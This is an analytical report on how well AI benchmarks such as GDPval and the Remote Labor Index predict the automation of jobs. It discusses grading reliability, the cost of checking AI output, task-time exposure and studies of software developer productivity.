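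The calculation also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its work. If experts missed one in ten of these mistakes, average damage of about $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 that a single checked attempt saves per task.

### Projects that clients paid for

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from existing work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each example of their past work. The researchers also added some projects from other professionals who had published their work online, and commissioned a few.

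Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the input files and the version the professional delivered. Together they took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. These choices make the projects easier to grade but favour work with something to look at or listen to.

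Graders study the brief and compare the machine's version with the professional's. They decide whether a reasonable client would reject the machine's version, accept it as equally good, or find it better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects on which graders choose one of the last two answers. Graders know which version is the professional's, unlike in GDPval.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is little evidence that the graders were reliable. The best model passed only 2.5% of projects at launch, and two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them would agree 95% of the time. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show that these graders were more reliable than GDPval's, who agreed 71% of the time.

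The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build an automated judge, which could make grading cheaper. The researchers adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four older models matched the 3.3% given by human graders. On two newer models, it was much more lenient than the human graders. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with their 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with their 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

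One architecture project shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, unfinished 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening the model in the right software, which current AI systems are poor at using.

### From 2.5% to 41%

Automation rates have risen quickly since the test appeared in October 2025. In the table, the number of projects follows from each published rate.

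| Date of result | System | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
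| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety has published two figures for the share of freelance projects Fable 5 completed. Its newsletter, *AISN #76*, gave 16.1%, while its results page gives 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had judged only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% figure corresponds to 35 of those 218 projects, and 15.8% to 38 of all 240. The Center presumably tested the other 22 after the government lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 passed three of them. The 15.8% figure is the better one because it covers all the projects.

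The November figures need more caution because *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes all three scores from Anthropic's own comparisons. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company probably didn't produce the scores alone, though, since 230 of the projects are private and Scale's staff run the human grading, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

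The sixfold rise between October 2025 and July 2026 is too large to be chance. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 5% for the first score and 12% to 21% for Fable 5's. Better models caused only part of the rise, because the researchers also improved the agents' working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

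Brand and Burnham say that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with the longer time limit and extra software. The critic and the newer agent software came later, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the rise from 4% to 15.8% came from these additions and how much from the models.

Using a model with this success rate may not save money either. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of model use per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If every Fable 5 attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price of $633. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the one attempt in six that was acceptable.

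Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of all 240 projects if a machine does each project that it can do for less than the freelancer. This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them, so it overstates what a client would save, as "100 times cheaper" does.

### Why are the scores so different?

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between the two tests to the content and context of their tasks. The content probably matters most. GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing, and they usually produce text, spreadsheets or slides. Tasks in the Remote Labor Index include modelling an engagement ring in 3D, animating an advertisement in time with a voice recording, and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Brand and Burnham note that AI models are generally weaker with images and sound than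 with text.

The software adds to the difficulty. Agents on a Linux computer can't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, a design program, so they use less capable alternatives. In another early setup, agents made videos with Google's Veo 3, which has trouble rendering text. A low score for an advertisement could therefore reflect the video generator's weaknesses as much as the agent's.

Task length doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, while OpenAI gives an average of 7 hours for GDPval tasks. In GDPval, models do best on tasks that take less than two hours and worse as tasks get longer. But in the Remote Labor Index, their success rates stay level or rise slightly with the time a project took the freelancer. They still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some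 digital art and programming projects in minutes. This evidence is thin because Fable 5 passed only 38 projects. If we divided all the projects into four groups by length, each group would have only about ten successes.

APEX-Agents, the third test in Epoch's review, gives another reason to doubt that task length determines how well AI does. Mercor, a company, built the test from 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours on average. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best score on GDPval's much longer tasks. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because Mercor revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, and a model marks the answers against a list of criteria instead of comparing them with a professional's work. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the agents would do better with simpler tools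 than the 79 they have.

The grading questions differ too, but neither test is clearly harder as a result. GDPval's graders choose the better version, so an acceptable report loses if the professional's is slightly better. The same report might pass in the Remote Labor Index, where graders judge whether a client would accept it as satisfying the brief equally well. But a bad version can win in GDPval if the professional's is even worse, and graders don't know which version is the machine's, so they can't mark it down for that. Grading the same work under both sets of rules would show how much the difference in rules affects the results.

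The instructions probably account for less of the gap, because both tests give the model all the information it needs and nothing irrelevant. But such complete instructions help explain why models may do better on the tests than they would in an office. OpenAI tested this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

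APEX-Agents makes finding the relevant information part of the task. A model asked whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law has to find the relevant documents among files about another client and other countries' privacy laws. Models' low scores on it may partly reflect this, though Brand and Burnham can't tell whether the irrelevant files resemble those in a real office.

### What would a high score mean?

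Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on all three tests, but they don't think even top scores would mean AI could do these jobs from start to finish. In every test, the model gets one set of instructions and produces one result. It never has to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback or manage several projects at once. Brand and Burnham expect workers to carry out less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents.

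This is compatible with Patwardhan and colleagues' main claim, which is only that the best models are approaching experts "in deliverable quality". They also acknowledge that GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or a company's own software. The cost calculation also supports Brand and Burnham's prediction, since checking accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost once a model succeeds every time.

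Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the first Remote Labor Index scores that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond AI. The index's projects don't support so broad a conclusion, because they leave out back-end programming and include relatively little writing and research, where models do better. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the rising score "directly captures" how fast remote work is being automated. The projects don't support that claim either, because progress on the index's 3D design and animation projects could be faster or slower than progress in bookkeeping or customer service.

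We would still learn more about freelancers from a high score than Brand and Burnham's general conclusion suggests. A freelancer often sells a single finished project, so a client who can get an acceptable version from a machine may not need to hire anyone. An employee who hands one report to a machine still has the rest of the job to do. However, the test leaves out discussions between freelancer and client, and a client who can't judge a 3D model may still want to pay someone who can.

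Epoch has since tested six newer models on its own work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the freelance projects. One research organisation's work isn't representative of office work in general, but the result supports Brand and Burnham's view that a model can do well on self-contained projects and still fall short of what an employer needs.

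## Why does success on tasks not automate whole jobs?

To predict whether a machine that can do a task will automate the whole job, a forecaster has to know how much of the job the task takes up, what happens to the rest of the work, and whether the finished result is good enough to use. The best evidence comes from software development, because nearly every step leaves a record.

### How much time does each task take?

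O*NET lists record-keeping as one of a massage therapist's tasks, just as it lists massage. Under a rubric based on one by Rock and colleagues, 44% of the occupation's tasks are exposed to language models, including keeping treatment records and writing treatment plans. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the exposed tasks take only 16% of a therapist's working time.

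O*NET's surveys record how often workers say they do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues converted the answers into a number of times per day. They then had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of tasks within each occupation by how long each takes to do once, and combined the results into a ranking. They used a linear program, which finds the best values under a set of constraints, to choose durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day. They had first asked the model for the durations directly, but its answers added up to more hours than people work.

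| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Training and development managers | 35% | 89% |

Weighting tasks by time lowered exposure for most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, and the newcomers included actuaries, statisticians and economists. Jobs that dropped out can still be highly exposed. Telemarketers, for example, dropped out with 86% of their time exposed, because the occupation in 25th place now had 87%.

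Steele and Cruz found that the choice of task weights hardly mattered, but they compared equal weights with importance ratings, neither of which measures time. Rock and colleagues used the distinction between core and supplemental tasks, which explains only 1.3% of the variation in the new time estimates.

The estimates are uncertain because the same ranking of tasks by duration can fit very different working days. Suppose a clerk works seven hours a day, answering five calls and writing one report, and the report takes longer than a call. The calls could take six minutes each and the report six and a half hours, or the calls could take an hour each and the report two hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues narrow the range by requiring a minimum difference in duration between neighbouring tasks in the ranking. That minimum is an assumption, and for 64% of occupations they had to drop part of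 the ranking to find any solution.

In each of five occupations, 10 or 11 workers also ranked their own tasks by duration. Their combined rankings correlated with the estimated ones at 0.50 to 0.66, about as well as individual workers agreed with their group. This supports the estimated order of the tasks, but nobody timed them. The 89% figure for training and development managers seems high for a job that presumably involves a lot of time with other people.

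### What happens to the rest of the work?

Suppose machines take over tasks that fill 80% of a worker's week, and the other tasks take as long as before. Each unit of output then needs a fifth as much of the worker's time, so output per worker can rise at most fivefold. In general, if machines take over a share *a* of the worker's time, the limit is 1/(1 − *a*).

The gain is much smaller if the work only gets faster. A model that halved the time actuaries spend on their exposed tasks would raise their output per hour by 80%, while one that eliminated that time would raise it about ninefold.

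The limit applies to output and doesn't protect jobs. If clients want no more work than before, one worker in five is enough.

The fivefold figure also assumes that workers can spend all the time they save on the remaining tasks. A programmer who has to wait for a colleague's approval may not be able to. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model software production as a chain in which each step combines the output of the previous step with new effort. If the effort at a step stays fixed while the output reaching it grows by a factor A, the step's own output grows by a factor of:

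[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the step's output initially depends on what it receives from the previous step, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate from data on developers that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code that reaches a reviewer raises the reviewer's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

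### When one error spoils the result

A machine that usually succeeds at each step of a job can still usually fail at the whole job. Suppose the job has ten steps that all have to be right, and the machine gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the machine gets the whole job right 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time.

Catching errors helps a great deal. If someone finds and repairs four in five errors at each step, success per step rises to 98% and success on the whole job to 82%. But checking takes time, which reduces the savings, as in OpenAI's cost calculation for GDPval.

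The 35% figure is too low if a machine's errors are concentrated on a few difficult jobs, because it will then complete more of the others. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, which always completed some tasks of a given length and always failed others. METR's tasks also contain many steps, so their success rates already include the effect of errors accumulating within a task.

Reliability also affects whether automating a single step makes sense. If a result depends on ten people who each get their step right 99% of the time, it will be correct about 90% of the time. Replacing one of them with a machine that is right 90% of the time lowers this to about 82%. An employer may reasonably refuse even a free machine if a mistake at its step wastes everyone else's work. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

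### What task lists leave out

Much of what workers know about their jobs isn't in any instructions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the tasks in laboratory experiments are typically self-contained and need little prior knowledge. The developers they studied had worked on their projects for five years on average. Such a developer may know why an odd piece of code is there and which changes the other contributors will reject. An employer can write some of this down for a machine, but only after somebody realises that the machine needs it.

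A person may also have to be responsible for the work. Actuaries, for example, sometimes testify before public agencies. A model could draft the testimony, but the agency may want a witness it can question and hold to account. Such requirements keep a person involved but may not keep many people employed, because one actuary could sign off on work that five used to do. If that actuary has too little time to read the work, the signature provides little protection.

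Some work exists only because a person does it. Computers have played chess better than any person for many years, but spectators still follow tournaments between people. Some massage clients might refuse a machine that was technically as good as a therapist. O*NET's task statements describe what workers do, but not whether customers care who does it. But these preferences can change, as they did when many bank customers got used to cash machines.

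### What happened when programmers used AI

In early 2025, a METR study by Becker and colleagues tested whether AI saved experienced developers time on their usual work. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster.

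The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are old models, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who were also in the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

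METR considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, and thinks they probably underestimate it. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Participants who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

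Even an accurate measure of time saved wouldn't show how much more value people produce, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days. The researcher has in one sense saved days of work, but might never have thought the dashboard worth that much effort.

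Demirer and colleagues looked at output instead, following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three successive kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

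| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any.

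They attribute the pattern to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Padding may be a simpler explanation for part of it, since Becker and colleagues warn that AI can write longer code that does no more than a shorter version would. If much of the 17-fold increase in lines is padding, the later steps received less extra work than the line count suggests, and the estimated elasticity of 0.25 is too low. Padding is a weaker explanation for the drop between pull requests and releases. The study also provides little evidence about software that companies build for internal use, and software may not be typical of other work.

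*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI use probably accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. In their preferred estimate, output rose 1.46-fold, starting with a rise of about 12% on adoption and growing as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of about 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in their basic model, and neither of the stricter estimates is statistically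 significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

### Can firms reorganise around the machines?

Task lists describe work that firms have arranged for people to do. A firm that rearranges the work may not need a machine for every task on the list. With self-service tills, for example, customers scan their own shopping, so the shop doesn't need a machine that can scan it for them. If many firms can rearrange work in this way, ratings based on today's tasks understate how much work machines could take over.

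The company that He and colleagues studied did something like this with code review. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If every change had still needed a careful human review, output would probably have stalled. Instead, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

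The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly. But reversals don't capture every defect, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company may have automated part of its review, or it may have accepted a lower standard of review without yet seeing the consequences.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The reason may be that AI helps most where a firm can arrange the work to suit it. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could explain the difference instead. He et al. note that investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also changed their workflows and skills.

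In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that takes over a later step raises final output more than an equally powerful tool at an earlier step, because fewer human steps follow it. A step that a machine can do without any human review is no longer a bottleneck. But as long as one essential step depends on a fixed amount of human effort, total output has a ceiling. Some limits are also outside the firm. A software company can redesign its own production, but it can't increase the time its customers have to use apps.

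Reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean fewer workers either. In He and colleagues' data, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have risen by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had written little code before, and the company may have been growing anyway. Still, output per developer roughly doubled without a fall in the number of people writing code.

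The limits calculated from today's task lists therefore apply only while the process stays the same. A forecaster who expects reorganisation to remove those limits should say which human step will disappear and why customers, regulators or colleagues will accept the result without that step.

### Testing people and machines together

Most of the tests in earlier sections compare a machine with a person. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains how to score them. The team's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Researchers measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and estimate how much an extra minute of human time adds to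 performance.

Suppose such a test of report writing gave these invented scores:

| Who does the work | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person alone, 60 minutes | 70 |
| AI alone | 60 |
| AI with 10 minutes of a person's time | 85 |
| AI with 60 minutes of a person's time | 87 |

A head-to-head test would show only that the person wins by ten points, which suggests that the employer should leave the job as it is. The joint test shows that the first ten minutes of human time add 25 points and the next fifty add two, so an employer would probably keep people for about a sixth of the time they spend now. Joint tests are therefore better for estimating how much human work a task will still need, while head-to-head tests are better for deciding whether to hand the task over to a machine completely.

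Testing people and AI separately can't predict how well they will perform together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of research with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. It also cites evidence that making an AI system more accurate can make a team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming. Of its 15 best performers, 12 reported relying on AI for strategy, though this doesn't show that it caused their success.

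Kulveit and colleagues want joint tests mainly because they think comparing machines with people steers developers towards replacing workers. They suggest keeping solo tests, which are fast and cheap, for basic screening, and using simulated users during development and real participants close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably underrepresent people's fatigue, emotions and biases.

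Studies with real participants also have problems. In He and colleagues' study, developers' gains were still growing nine months after they adopted AI, so an afternoon's test of people new to AI could greatly understate what an experienced team can do with it. METR also found that many developers no longer want to work without AI, which makes it harder to measure how well people do alone.
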